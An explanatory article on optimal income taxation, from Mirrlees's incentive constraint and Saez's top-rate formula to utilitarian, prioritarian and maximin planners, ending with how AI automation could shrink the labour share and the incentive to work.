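# Optimal redistribution when automation removes the incentive to work

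## How do economists work out the best tax on wages?

Optimal taxation is the study of which taxes and transfers give the highest social welfare, given how people respond to them. To measure social welfare, economists choose a rule, called a social welfare function, that combines everyone's wellbeing into one measure. The rule can be utilitarian (add up everyone's wellbeing), prioritarian (add it up, but give more weight to gains for people who are worse off) or maximin (consider only the worst-off person).

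Any of these rules gives a strong case for moving money from rich to poor, because an extra dollar does more for someone living on $15,000 a year than for someone living on $500,000. In 1897 the economist Francis Edgeworth concluded that if everyone's income before tax were fixed, and everyone got the same benefit from the same spending, a utilitarian government should tax all income at 100% and hand the money back in equal shares. Hardly anyone recommends this for a real economy, because people who keep nothing of what they earn have little reason to earn it. In the standard theory, redistribution is limited only by how much people reduce their earnings in response to it.

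Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider machines that can do practically all economically valuable work, and warn that labour income could shrink as a tax base just when the need for redistribution is greatest. But if wages become a small part of income, a fall in labour supply also reduces output only slightly, which weakens the main argument for keeping taxes and transfers modest. How much weaker the argument becomes depends on how it works in an economy where most income still comes from wages.

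### The government sees earnings, not ability

The modern theory begins with the British economist James Mirrlees. In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, Mirrlees (1971) started with a government that would like to take from people who can earn a lot and give to people who cannot, but has no way to observe what someone could earn. He considered several possible indicators (IQ, degrees, address, age, colour) and settled on income as the most natural and probably the most reliable. But people control their own income, and he wrote that a tax that used it to equalise everyone's position would "completely discourage unpleasant work".

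In his model, everyone has the same tastes for consumption and time off, and people differ only in their skill, n. Someone with skill n who works for a time y supplies ny units of labour. The government sees ny and announces how much a person may consume at each level of it. Each person then chooses the working time that suits them best. The government anticipates these choices and looks for the schedule that gives the highest social welfare without promising more consumption than the economy will produce.

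Suppose a surgeon can earn $100 an hour and a cleaner $20, and both work 2,000 hours a year. They earn $200,000 and $40,000. But the surgeon could also earn $40,000 by working only 400 hours, and the tax office could not then tell her apart from the cleaner. If she values an hour of free time at $30, the 1,600 hours she gains are worth $48,000 to her. So she will keep working full time only if earning $200,000 leaves her at least $48,000 more after tax than earning $40,000. The government can therefore take at most $112,000, or 70%, of the extra $160,000. If it takes more, she cuts her hours and collects any transfer meant for the cleaner, and there is less revenue to pay for it.

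Economists call this the incentive constraint. Write c for consumption, z for earnings, w for the hourly wage and u for wellbeing, which rises with consumption and falls with hours. With H for the able person and L for the less able one, the constraint is

u(c_H, z_H / w_H) ≥ u(c_L, z_L / w_H)

The left side is the able person's wellbeing when she earns a high income. The right side is her wellbeing when she earns only as much as a low earner, which would take her only z_L / w_H hours.

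Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, describe limited information as the key constraint on tax policy in this literature. A government that could observe ability could charge a surgeon a fixed tax based on her ability, whatever she earned, and she would keep every dollar of her last hour's pay. Rough proxies for ability exist, such as height, since taller people earn more on average. But Diamond and Saez (2011), in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, dismiss a height tax as socially unacceptable, so in practice governments tax earnings instead.

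Mirrlees acknowledged that his model left out saving, migration and differences in taste, among other things. He also thought that one of its central assumptions, that people choose their hours by rational calculation, might be seriously unrealistic at high incomes, where people sometimes seem to work for reasons that have little to do with pay.

### A flat tax with an equal transfer

Mirrlees let the tax schedule take any shape, which makes the solution hard to read. A simpler version keeps the same trade-off. The government taxes all earnings at one rate, t, and shares out the revenue as a universal transfer, an equal payment to everyone whether or not they work. (It has no other spending to pay for.)

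The best rate depends on two quantities. The first is the elasticity of earnings, e, which is the percentage by which total earnings rise when the share people keep, 1 − t, rises by one per cent. The second, G, is the average of people's welfare weights when each person counts in proportion to their earnings. A person's welfare weight is the social value of one more dollar for that person, scaled so that the simple average across people is 1.

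Suppose half the population earns $20,000 and half earns $100,000, and the government gives them weights of 1.6 and 0.4. Then G is (1.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100) / (20 + 100), which is 0.6. High earners pay most of a flat tax, so collecting a dollar does only 60 cents' worth of harm, while handing out a dollar equally does a full dollar's worth of good.

Now raise the rate by a tiny amount, dt, when average earnings are Z.

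- If nobody changes their behaviour, the government collects Z·dt more per person and hands it out, a gain of Z·dt.
- Taxpayers lose that same money. Society values their loss at G·Z·dt.
- People earn less. The share they keep has fallen by a proportion dt/(1 − t), so earnings fall by e·Z·dt/(1 − t), and the government loses t times that amount in revenue.

The calculation leaves out the harm to people who now work less because, for a small tax change, that harm is practically zero. Someone who has already chosen the hours that suit them best is indifferent about the last one, so giving it up does them almost no harm. But the government loses the tax on that hour, and this lost revenue is the whole efficiency cost.

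At the best rate the gain and the losses cancel, so 1 − G − e·t/(1 − t) = 0. Rearranged, that is

t = (1 − G) / (1 − G + e)

With e = 0.25 and G = 0.6, the rate is 0.4 / 0.65, or 62%. With G = 0, it is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. G is zero for a maximin planner if the worst-off person earns nothing, because the planner then gives no weight to the losses of people with earnings and aims only for the largest possible transfer. The 80% rate therefore also maximises revenue, and a higher rate would shrink the transfer.

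| Elasticity e | Best rate if G = 0.6 | Best rate if G = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 67% |
| 1 | 29% | 50% |

Suppose the elasticity stays at 0.25 whatever the tax rate. At a 62% tax, average earnings are 79% of what they would be with no tax, and the transfer is 48% of that untaxed level. At an 80% tax, earnings fall to 67% and the transfer rises to 53%. Raising the tax from 62% to 80% therefore lowers earnings by 12 percentage points and raises the transfer by 5. A planner with G = 0 would accept that trade, but one with G = 0.6 would not.

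G in the formula changes with t. Higher taxes and transfers bring people's after-tax incomes closer together, so their welfare weights converge and G rises towards 1. Strictly, one has to solve for the rate and the weights together. The elasticity, e, may also change with t. Still, the smaller e is, the higher the best rate, and as e approaches zero, that rate approaches Edgeworth's 100% for any G below 1.

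### The rate on top earners

Actual income taxes have brackets, and in 2001 Emmanuel Saez gave a formula for the top one. The reasoning is the same as for the flat tax, with one complication. A higher rate in the top bracket raises money only on the part of people's income above the threshold, but when top earners cut back, the percentage fall applies to their whole income. The response therefore weighs more heavily against the revenue. A number called a, the ratio of top earners' average income to their average excess over the threshold, captures how much more heavily:

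t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e)

Here g is the average welfare weight of people in the top bracket. Diamond and Saez put American figures into the formula. The top 1% of tax filers had incomes above roughly $400,000 and averaged about $1.2 million, so their average income above that threshold was $800,000 and a was 1.5. The value of a hardly changes at higher thresholds, because top incomes closely follow a Pareto distribution and a is its parameter.

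Diamond and Saez estimated that if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, an extra dollar at the average income of the top 1% in 2007 was worth only 3.9% as much as an extra dollar for the median family. They therefore treated g as zero. With e = 0.25, the best top rate is then 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.25), or 73%. The American top rate at the time was 42.5%, counting federal, state, Medicare and sales taxes. The same formula would justify that rate only if the elasticity were 0.9, or if society valued an extra dollar for a top earner at 72 cents.

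Efraim Sadka and Jesus Seade showed in the 1970s that the best marginal rate on the very highest earner is zero, because there is nobody above to collect from and a positive rate on that person's last dollar only discourages work. This seems to contradict the results above, but Diamond and Saez reply that it applies to exactly one person. Even at the threshold for the 400 highest incomes in the United States in 2007, which was $138.8 million, the parameter a was only 1.67, and it would have to be infinite for the best rate to be zero.

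The best rate is lower further down the income scale. Diamond and Saez calculate a rate of 49% at an income of $100,000, assuming that a dollar for people above that income is worth half as much as an average dollar.

### Hours, income and the choice to work at all

The number e in the flat-tax formula includes both a substitution effect and an income effect, because a higher tax rate also funds a bigger transfer. The substitution effect arises when a tax cuts what an extra hour pays. People then give up less spending by taking time off, so they take more of it. The income effect is the response to being richer or poorer overall. A tax leaves an earner poorer and pushes them to work more, while a transfer leaves the recipient richer and pushes them to work less.

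If a pay rise barely changes people's hours, the income and substitution effects may be cancelling out, so taxes could still discourage work. A pay cut makes people poorer, which pushes them to work more and offsets some of the substitution effect. When the government returns tax revenue as transfers, the average person is about as well off as before, so most of that offset disappears and the substitution effect remains.

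People also decide whether to work at all, and that choice depends less on the tax on the next dollar than on the total change in income from taking the job. Suppose someone out of work receives $10,000, loses all of it on taking a $24,000 job, and pays $2,000 in tax on the wages. The job leaves them $12,000 better off, so the tax and the lost payment together equal half of the wages, even if the tax rate on one more dollar is only 10% or 20%. A universal transfer removes part of this problem because the worker keeps the payment. But wages are still taxed, and the income effect remains, since a person with enough to live on may not want the job.

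In Mirrlees's model people only adjust their hours, so the best policy is a generous payment to people with no earnings, withdrawn quickly as they begin to earn. Diamond and Saez argue that this gets low-paid work wrong. They cite evidence that financial incentives have a large effect on whether people work, for instance among American single mothers after Congress expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but much less effect on hours. Where the decision to take a job dominates, they conclude, low earners should receive more than people who do not work. If the current system withdraws benefits as people earn, someone who takes a low-paid job because of a slightly larger subsidy still costs the government less than they did out of work.

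### How large the responses are

Diamond and Saez describe 0.25 as a mid-range estimate of the elasticity of top incomes, but estimates vary widely. They cite a study by Jonathan Gruber and Saez that put the elasticity for high earners at 0.57 for taxable income and 0.17 for income before deductions. These figures give best top tax rates of 54% and 80%.

Much of that gap comes from tax avoidance. American investors realised capital gains in 1986, before a tax increase on them, and executives cashed in stock options in 1992, before the top rate rose in 1993. Reported income jumped, but people hadn't necessarily changed how much they worked. As of 2011, according to Diamond and Saez, no compelling study had found large changes in real economic activity among top earners. They therefore regard 0.57 as an upper bound, since governments can reduce the avoidance part by closing loopholes.

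Slow responses are harder to measure. High taxes might discourage people from training for well-paid careers, and a comparison of incomes a few years either side of a reform would miss this. Diamond and Saez found little convincing evidence either way. The uncertainty matters because the best tax rate depends heavily on e. In the table above, raising e from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the G = 0.6 rate from 80% to 44%, a bigger change than setting G to zero makes when e is 0.25.

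Newer work questions whether there is a single elasticity to find. Berger, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Power with Worker and Firm Heterogeneity*, separate how many hours people work from which firm they work for. In the model they estimate, the elasticity of hours sits close to zero. The elasticity of firm choice averages 3.86. (This figure is not a rival to 0.25. It measures how readily workers change employers over pay, and much of what one firm gains in staff another loses.)

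Workers' choice of firm matters for taxes because employers exploit it. A firm whose workers will not leave over a modest difference in pay can pay them less than they produce, and in the model the shortfall averages 35%, weighted by earnings. Berger, Herkenhoff and colleagues had already explained in *Monopsony Amplifies Distortions from Progressive Taxes* (2023) how progressive taxes, which take a rising share as income rises, make this worse. If a firm offers $1,000 more, recruits keep $800 of it at a marginal tax rate of 20% but only $500 at 50%. At the higher rate the raise attracts fewer people, so the firm has less reason to offer it, and wages fall.

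In the 2026 paper, more progressive taxes make labour supply less elastic, lead firms to widen the gap between pay and output, and make workers sort less well into the most productive firms. Taking these effects into account cuts the optimal degree of progressivity by a third and the welfare gain from it by two thirds.

This complicates the simple formula, in which a low elasticity supports more redistribution. In Berger and colleagues' model, the tax system itself lowers the elasticity, and employers get some of the benefit. An elasticity measured under today's taxes may therefore be a poor guide to much higher taxes. How much taxes lower the elasticity depends on the model and on the facts the researchers fitted it to, one of which is that more productive firms face less responsive workers. Studies of the United States and Brazil support this, but a study of Norway found that higher-wage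 firms face more responsive workers.

### Why the usual advice spares saving and machines

The analysis so far covers only wages. Diamond and Saez trace the academic case against taxing income from capital mainly to two results about saving, and a separate theorem covers taxes on machines.

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that a government gains nothing by taxing some goods more heavily than others if it can tax earnings on any schedule and everyone has the same tastes among goods, however many hours they work. Saving is a way of buying goods later, so a tax on its normal return (the return just high enough to make an investment worthwhile) is in effect a heavier tax on later consumption. Korinek and Lockwood list leaving that return untaxed among the theory's main lessons for today's economy.

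Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd reached a similar answer in the mid-1980s with a different argument. The effect of taxing the return to saving every year compounds over time. At a 5% interest rate, a 30% tax reduces what a saved dollar will buy by about 13% after ten years and about 44% after forty. If people plan over an endless horizon, this loss keeps growing, so the best rate falls to zero in the long run. Diamond and Saez think the conditions behind both results are too fragile to settle policy, and they favour taxing capital income.

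In 1971, Diamond and Mirrlees showed in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* that a government free to tax every consumer good at any rate should not tax the goods that firms sell to one another, provided no private profits escape tax. These goods include robots and data centres that one company sells to another. Taxing them would raise consumer prices, as taxing final goods does, but it would also push firms into a wasteful mix of inputs, so the government does better to tax final goods. The theorem does not rule out taxing the people who own the machines. As Diamond and Saez point out, a tax on households' capital income changes how much people save but does not make production wasteful.

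## How do utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin planners differ?

The best tax rate depends on how people respond to taxes and on welfare weights, which studies of behaviour cannot determine. Each weight combines how much an extra dollar adds to a person's wellbeing, u, with how much society values an addition to that person's wellbeing. Utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin planners can agree on the first but disagree on the second.

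- The utilitarian maximises W = Σ u.
- The prioritarian maximises W = Σ G(u), where G rises more and more slowly as u increases.
- The maximin planner maximises W = min u.

Mirrlees used a function that can represent all three planners, G(u) = −(1/β)e^(−βu), where β sets how much priority the planner gives to the worse off. The planner becomes utilitarian as β approaches zero and maximin as β grows without limit.

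To get actual weights, suppose that wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, c. Doubling someone's consumption then always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, whether they start at $20,000 or $100,000. The utilitarian maximises the sum of log c. A prioritarian with β = 1 applies −e^(−u) to log c, which gives −1/c, and maximises the sum of that. The maximin planner maximises the lowest c. An extra dollar is worth 1/c to the utilitarian and 1/c² to the prioritarian. In a society with equal numbers of people consuming $20,000, $50,000 and $200,000, the weights are:

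| Consumption | Utilitarian (log c) | Prioritarian (−1/c) | Maximin (lowest c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 3 |
| $50,000 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0 |
| $200,000 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 |

These weights determine how much waste each planner will tolerate. If the government takes a dollar from someone on $200,000 and some of it is lost before it reaches someone on $20,000, the utilitarian approves if at least 10 cents arrive, the prioritarian if at least one cent arrives, and the maximin planner if anything arrives.

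A utilitarian could also use −1/c, if they believed that wellbeing itself rises with consumption in that way. Tuomala and Weinzierl (2020), in *Prioritarianism and Optimal Taxation*, report Louis Kaplow's complaint that tax theorists often merge how wellbeing rises with consumption with how much priority the worse off should get. Mirrlees later wrote that he had used the function G to see how a more inequality-averse measure of wellbeing would change policy, and had never meant to stop adding up utilities. So −1/c is prioritarian only if log c is the right measure of wellbeing. Evidence can help settle how wellbeing rises with consumption, but the degree of priority is a value judgement.

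### The sum of wellbeing

The economist John Harsanyi argued for maximising the sum of wellbeing in a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In his example, a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, he must choose between capitalism and socialism as if he had an equal chance of occupying every position in each society. Harsanyi argued that a rational person would then pick the society with the highest expected utility, which is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, or average wellbeing across the n positions. When the population is fixed, maximising the average also maximises the sum.

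Harsanyi also derived the utilitarian sum from a few axioms. Suppose that each person has consistent preferences about risky choices, and so does the person making the moral judgement. Suppose also that this judge prefers A to B whenever somebody prefers A and nobody prefers B. Harsanyi proved that the judge must then maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the judge treats everyone alike, the weights are equal.

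Harsanyi measured utility by the risks people are willing to take. Critics, including the philosopher John Rawls, objected that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these choices show how much things matter to people. For example, someone who risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university evidently cares a great deal about education.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which Sattinger (2019) discusses. A utilitarian planner gives less income to people who get less wellbeing from it. Suppose a disabled person gets half as much wellbeing as someone else from any income, so that their wellbeing is ½ log c and the other person's is log c, where c is income in thousands of dollars. If the two share $120,000, total wellbeing is greatest when the disabled person gets $40,000 and the other person gets $80,000. The disabled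 person would be worse off even with equal incomes, and the planner widens that gap.

Some expensive needs instead lead a utilitarian planner to give a person more. If a disabled person must spend $30,000 on care to reach the position from which others start, u is log(c − 30), and the same planner gives them $75,000 and the other person $45,000. Sen's objection therefore applies to people whom money helps relatively little. A utilitarian can defend giving such people less, since someone with an even chance of being either person would want the money to go where it does the most good. But this is a poor answer to a disabled person in that position, who never had the chance to be the other one. Sen and Williams object to adding up people's utilities at all, writing that individuals matter no more in a utilitarian total than individual petrol tanks do in figures for national petrol consumption.

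### Extra weight for the worse off

Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice* describes a choice between raising Andre's wellbeing and raising Beatrice's by the same amount, when Andre is worse off. A utilitarian is indifferent, while a prioritarian helps Andre. Because the gains in wellbeing are equal, the prioritarian's preference doesn't depend on a dollar doing more for a poor person.

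The philosopher Derek Parfit, who set out prioritarianism in a 1991 lecture, contrasted it with a belief in equality. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that blinding the sighted would be better in one respect, since it would leave them no better off than those already blind. A prioritarian sees nothing good in it, and thinks gains to the worse off matter more because of how badly off they are, whether or not anyone else is doing better.

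When outcomes are uncertain, a prioritarian can reject a policy that everyone affected prefers. Suppose one policy gives each of two people a wellbeing of 4.5 for certain, while another uses a coin toss to decide who gets 9 and who gets 1. Each person has an expected wellbeing of 5 under the coin toss and prefers it, because these numbers already take account of how much people dislike risk. But a prioritarian who adds up square roots of wellbeing chooses the certain 4.5, by 4.24 to 4. Tuomala and Weinzierl name this as a major reason why economists distrust prioritarianism. A prioritarian can answer that one of the two people is bound to end up with 1, and that a policy should be judged by how people's lives turn out. Utilitarians face a different objection, because they see no improvement in moving a unit of wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one.

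Prioritarians must also say what level of wellbeing counts as zero. A common choice of G, the Atkinson form, raises wellbeing to a power or takes its logarithm. If G is the logarithm and wellbeing is log c, with c in thousands of dollars, a gain in wellbeing counts 1.8 times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000. If c is in dollars, it counts only 1.2 times as much, though only the unit has changed. With Mirrlees's function, the ratio is 10 in either unit, because adding the same constant to everyone's wellbeing does not affect the ranking of policies.

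The difficulty comes back when people differ in how they turn income into wellbeing. In the example of the disabled person, the prioritarian with −e^(−u) would give them about $82,000 of the $120,000, assuming the two people would be equally well off at an income of $1,000. If they would be equally well off at $1, the disabled person's share rises to $111,000. The utilitarian's $40,000 stays the same, because utilitarians need to compare only gains in wellbeing, not levels. Mirrlees made this point in his chapter of Sen and Williams's volume, arguing that he could say how much money would help him if he had no arms, but that his choices about money would not reveal how much worse off he would be.

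Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2018) explain in *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness* why tax theorists seldom face this problem. Theorists usually assume that everyone has the same utility function, which leaves the planner's aversion to inequality as the main ethical question. A planner can try several values of β, the degree of priority for the worse off, and see which policies remain optimal. Setting β = 0, which gives the worse off no extra priority, is also an ethical choice.

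### The worst-off person

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that economic inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the least advantaged. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Harsanyi set up almost the same choice but concluded that people would choose to maximize the sum of utility. He attributed the difference to Rawls's use of the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi called the rule irrational, and as a general guide it is. The risk of being hit by a car would stop someone who followed it strictly from ever crossing a road to collect a prize.

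Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, argued that maximin as a criterion for sharing things out is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and he set out to defend the criterion without relying on the rule. One of his arguments is that people who agree on the basic terms of their society cannot take the agreement back, so they should not accept terms that they could not honour from the lowest position. A utilitarian society may expect its poorest members to accept less so that people who already have more can gain. Another argument is that citizens can understand the maximin criterion and check whether their institutions meet it.

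Rawls identified the worst-off by their share of what he called primary goods, not by their wellbeing. These goods were rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He gave basic liberties priority, so a society could not trade them for higher incomes. Walraevens (2023), in *Rawls's maximin and optimal taxation theory*, traces how economists in the 1970s quickly turned this into a formula about the lowest utility, and calls the result unfaithful to Rawls. Kenneth Arrow argued that maximin was the limiting case of utilitarianism, reached as people's aversion to risk approaches infinity. Rawls objected that nobody can move smoothly from one moral conception to another by changing a parameter. Mirrlees's function uses β as this kind of parameter.

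The two versions treat Sen's case differently. In the example above, a planner who maximises the lowest wellbeing gives the disabled person about $110,000 of the $120,000, because money helps them so little that equalising wellbeing takes almost all of it. A planner who counts only income as a primary good ignores the disability and splits the money equally, which Sen also criticised.

Another objection to both versions is that they ignore large gains above the bottom. If one policy gives the poorest person $20,000 and everyone else $30,000, and another gives the poorest $19,999 and everyone else $100,000, a maximin planner chooses the first. A defender can reply that the choice is artificial, because if everyone else could have $100,000, the government could tax a little of it and make the poorest better off than under either policy. This is a good reply where taxes can move money with little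 loss, but it fails where money can hardly help the person at the bottom, such as someone with an untreatable illness. In that case, a maximin planner who measures wellbeing would spend almost without limit for tiny improvements.

### What each planner does about wages

The least able person in Mirrlees's model earns nothing, so the maximin planner wants only the largest possible transfer, as Stern (1976) points out in *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation*. The transfer is the revenue left after other government spending, so the planner sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue.

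If the poorest person has some earnings, the planner stops a little sooner, because that person pays the tax too. Suppose equal numbers of people earn $20,000, $50,000 and $200,000, and the elasticity of earnings is 0.25. The best flat rate for the maximin planner is then 76%, slightly below the 80% that maximises revenue. (An equal transfer also stops being the best tool if the worst-off person has unusual needs, which call for an extra payment to them in particular.)

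Mirrlees calculated the taxes that the other planners would choose, using a spread of skills based on earnings data from several countries. His utilitarian planner set marginal rates between 15% and 26%. With β = 1, they rose to between 19% and 39%. When the government needed 7% of output for its own spending, the utilitarian gave people with no earnings less than a fifth of average consumption, and almost everyone worked. Mirrlees admitted that he had expected his analysis to support high taxes.

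Atkinson later applied maximin to Mirrlees's model and, according to Stern, got a marginal tax rate of about 50% for the median person. In a 1973 paper, Atkinson remarked that the optimal rates under maximin were still lower than one would expect from such an egalitarian aim.

Stern thought the low rates came less from the planner's values than from an assumption about work. Mirrlees's formula for wellbeing implies that people swap goods for leisure rather readily. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of goods to leisure that people choose when an hour's pay rises by one per cent. It is 1 in Mirrlees's formula. Stern estimated 0.4, using data on American men whose wives did not have jobs, and calculated the best flat tax for a range of values. These are his results when the government has no other spending to pay for:

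| Elasticity of substitution | Plain sum | Fourfold weight at half the resources | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 75% | 95% or more |
| 0.4 | 22% | 48% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 29% | 62% |

The plain sum measures wellbeing in proportion to a person's resources, so it is less egalitarian than log c. The middle column weights a dollar four times as heavily for someone with half the resources, as −1/c does. A utilitarian with log c would fall between these two columns. All the rates rise as people become less willing to swap goods for leisure, and Stern proved that the best rate is 100% when the elasticity of substitution between the two is zero.

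Tuomala and Weinzierl ran newer simulations with a spread of skills fitted to Finnish incomes. Going from β = 0 to β = 1 raised tax rates a lot. Going from β = 1 to maximin raised them much less and barely changed the overall amount of redistribution. This seems to conflict with Stern, whose middle column is well below maximin, but Tuomala and Weinzierl applied Mirrlees's function to a measure of wellbeing from consumption that was already −1/c. Their β = 1 is therefore far more egalitarian than β = 1 applied to log c, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing which measure of wellbeing it is applied to.

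Tuomala and Weinzierl found that marginal rates under maximin fall as income rises. A high marginal rate on low earnings collects money from everyone who earns more, but discourages extra work only among people near that income. The maximin planner is willing to collect from all of them and doesn't care about inequality among people above the bottom. Average tax rates still rise with income, more steeply than under the other planners. But when Tuomala and Weinzierl used a different formula for wellbeing, marginal rates rose over almost the whole income range.

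Inequality in earning power can matter as much as the planner's values. When Mirrlees kept β = 1 but assumed a much wider spread of skills, marginal tax rates rose to between 49% and 60%, and 27% of people did no work.

Actual governments redistribute less than any of these planners would. Tuomala and Weinzierl collected studies that work backwards from existing taxes to the welfare weights that would justify them. In nearly all the developed countries they examined, the weights on people with fairly high incomes were too large to fit a prioritarian planner with log c. For the United States, the best fit generally gave gains in wellbeing more weight when they went to people who were already better off. Any error in the assumed elasticities would make these estimates less accurate, but surveys also suggest that Americans favor less redistribution than a utilitarian planner would choose. In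 one by Weinzierl, a majority preferred a tax that imposes an equal sacrifice of wellbeing on everyone to the utilitarian tax.

### If the government could see ability

All these calculations assume that the government sees only earnings. If it could see ability, a utilitarian government would choose a stranger allocation. The surgeon and the cleaner again earn $100 and $20 an hour. Each has 4,000 hours a year to divide between work and leisure, and wellbeing is the log of consumption plus the log of the share of time left free. The government can tell each how much to work and how much to consume.

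| Planner | Surgeon works | Surgeon consumes | Cleaner works | Cleaner consumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2,667 hours | $133,000 | 0 hours | $133,000 |
| Prioritarian (β = 1) | 2,472 hours | $153,000 | 0 hours | $94,000 |
| Maximin | 2,342 hours | $166,000 | 292 hours | $74,000 |

The utilitarian gives the surgeon and the cleaner the same consumption, because in this formula the value of an extra dollar does not depend on how much someone works. An hour of the surgeon's time produces five times as much as an hour of the cleaner's, so the surgeon does all the work and ends up worse off. Mirrlees found this result in 1971 and showed that it also holds for a prioritarian, who compensates the surgeon only partly. The maximin planner makes the two equally well off.

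In Sen and Williams's volume, Mirrlees argued that many people would be wrong to take this as proof of a flaw in utilitarianism, because a useful moral theory should sometimes surprise us. He also pointed out that the plan would break the incentive constraint, so when the government sees only earnings, the able end up better off than the less able.

The surgeon gets a bad deal only while her work is worth having. In Mirrlees's solution, the utilitarian planner asks someone to work only if a full day's labour would produce more than a day's consumption. Non-labour income raises everyone's consumption and therefore raises that threshold. If machines produce $100,000 a year for each of the two people, the surgeon works 2,000 hours and both consume $200,000. Once machines produce $400,000 each, which is what she could earn by working all 4,000 hours, all three planners excuse her from work. She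 then has the same consumption and free time as the cleaner, so they are equally well off. If machines also reduce what surgeons can earn, the planners excuse her sooner.

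## Could automation really end the incentive to work?

Once machines produce $400,000 for each person, all three planners excuse the surgeon from work, although she could still earn $100 an hour. She stops because that money no longer adds enough to what she already has. Automation could also remove her reason to work by pushing her pay down to almost nothing, or by leaving no employer willing to hire her.

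### Three ways to lose the reason to work

Suppose a cleaner has the same wellbeing formula as the surgeon (the log of consumption plus the log of the share of 4,000 hours left free) and receives some income, N, whether or not he works. He will take a job only if it pays more than N/4,000 an hour, a threshold economists call the reservation wage. If N is $10,000, his reservation wage is $2.50 an hour.

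Wages can fall below that threshold. If a machine can do an hour's cleaning for $2, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than $2 for it, and the cleaner stays at home. Without the $10,000, he would still work 2,000 hours a year for $4,000.

Wages can also become trivial compared with other income without falling. At $20 an hour, the cleaner works 1,750 hours a year if he has $10,000 of other income, 1,000 hours if he has $40,000, and not at all if he has $80,000. If his wage doubled, he would stop working when his other income reached $160,000. His hours depend on the ratio of other income to the wage, and machines can raise that ratio a lot without making his work any less useful.

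Finally, there may be no jobs at any wage people would accept. A human clerk's mistakes may cost an employer more than the clerk's work is worth, so the employer would not want the clerk even for free. Or the legal minimum wage may be higher than what an hour of human work brings in. How much joblessness follows depends partly on what wages workers will accept. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that some people may be willing to work for any wage.

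Very low pay and missing jobs require human work to lose its market value. Wages can become trivial without that, but only for a person who has a large income from elsewhere, and many people own nothing that would provide one. A cleaner with no shares and no transfer has as much reason to work when wages are 5% of national income as when they are 60%. Wages would become trivial for people like him only if the government paid them a large transfer.

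### When the labour share shrinks to nothing

The labour share is total pay divided by national income. How it changes as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ. This is the percentage by which firms increase the capital they use per worker when wages rise by one per cent relative to the cost of capital. (Stern's elasticity of substitution, between goods and leisure, describes people's tastes. This one describes production.)

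Suppose capital per worker rises by 1%. Firms will use all of it only if the cost of capital falls by 1/σ per cent relative to wages. If σ is 2, there is 1% more capital and each unit earns 0.5% less relative to wages, so capital's total income rises by about 0.5% relative to labour's. If σ is 0.5, the cost has to fall by 2%, and capital's income drops by about 1% relative to labour's. If σ is 1, the two changes cancel, so capital's income stays the same relative to labour's.

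With a production function in which σ is constant, used by the economist David Autor and his co-author B.N. Kausik among many others, the labour share is

(1 − α) / (1 − α + α·k^((σ−1)/σ))

Here k is capital per worker and α is the weight of capital in production. If k is 1 today and α is 0.4, the share starts at 60%, and this is what happens as capital accumulates:

| Capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
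|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times | 94% | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| 100 times | 99% | 60% | 37% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 60% | 27% | 5% |

If σ stays above 1, the exponent on k is positive, so the term with k grows without limit and workers' share of income goes to zero. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the share goes to 100%, because workers are the bottleneck. With σ = 0.5, a hundred times as much capital raises output by only two thirds. Even when σ is above 1, the share can fall slowly. At σ = 1.25, workers still get 27% of income after a thousandfold increase in capital.

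Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialised countries taken together. Other estimates they cite range from 0.5 to 1.5. If σ is below 1, adding more of today's machines would not shrink the labour share, so AI could shrink it only by changing σ itself.

Growiec and his co-authors describe how automation could end the incentive to work. In their model, production needs physical capital and thinking, which people or AI can supply. As long as some essential tasks need a human mind, those tasks limit output and the people who do them keep a share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, output can grow without human work, and labour's share falls towards zero as AI grows faster than the human workforce. The income goes to whichever essential input grows slowest, which they expect to be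 the computers and robots that AI runs on. For a time, a shortage of robots might help manual workers at the expense of office workers.

Automation could end the incentive to work only if machines can do every essential task and their number keeps growing relative to the number of workers.

### If capital replaces labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect AI to meet both conditions eventually. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

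They think Piketty was wrong about the past because extra hammers are of little use without extra hands. When the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. Robots that need no human hands would remove this limit. Extra robots would be useful however many there already were, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%.

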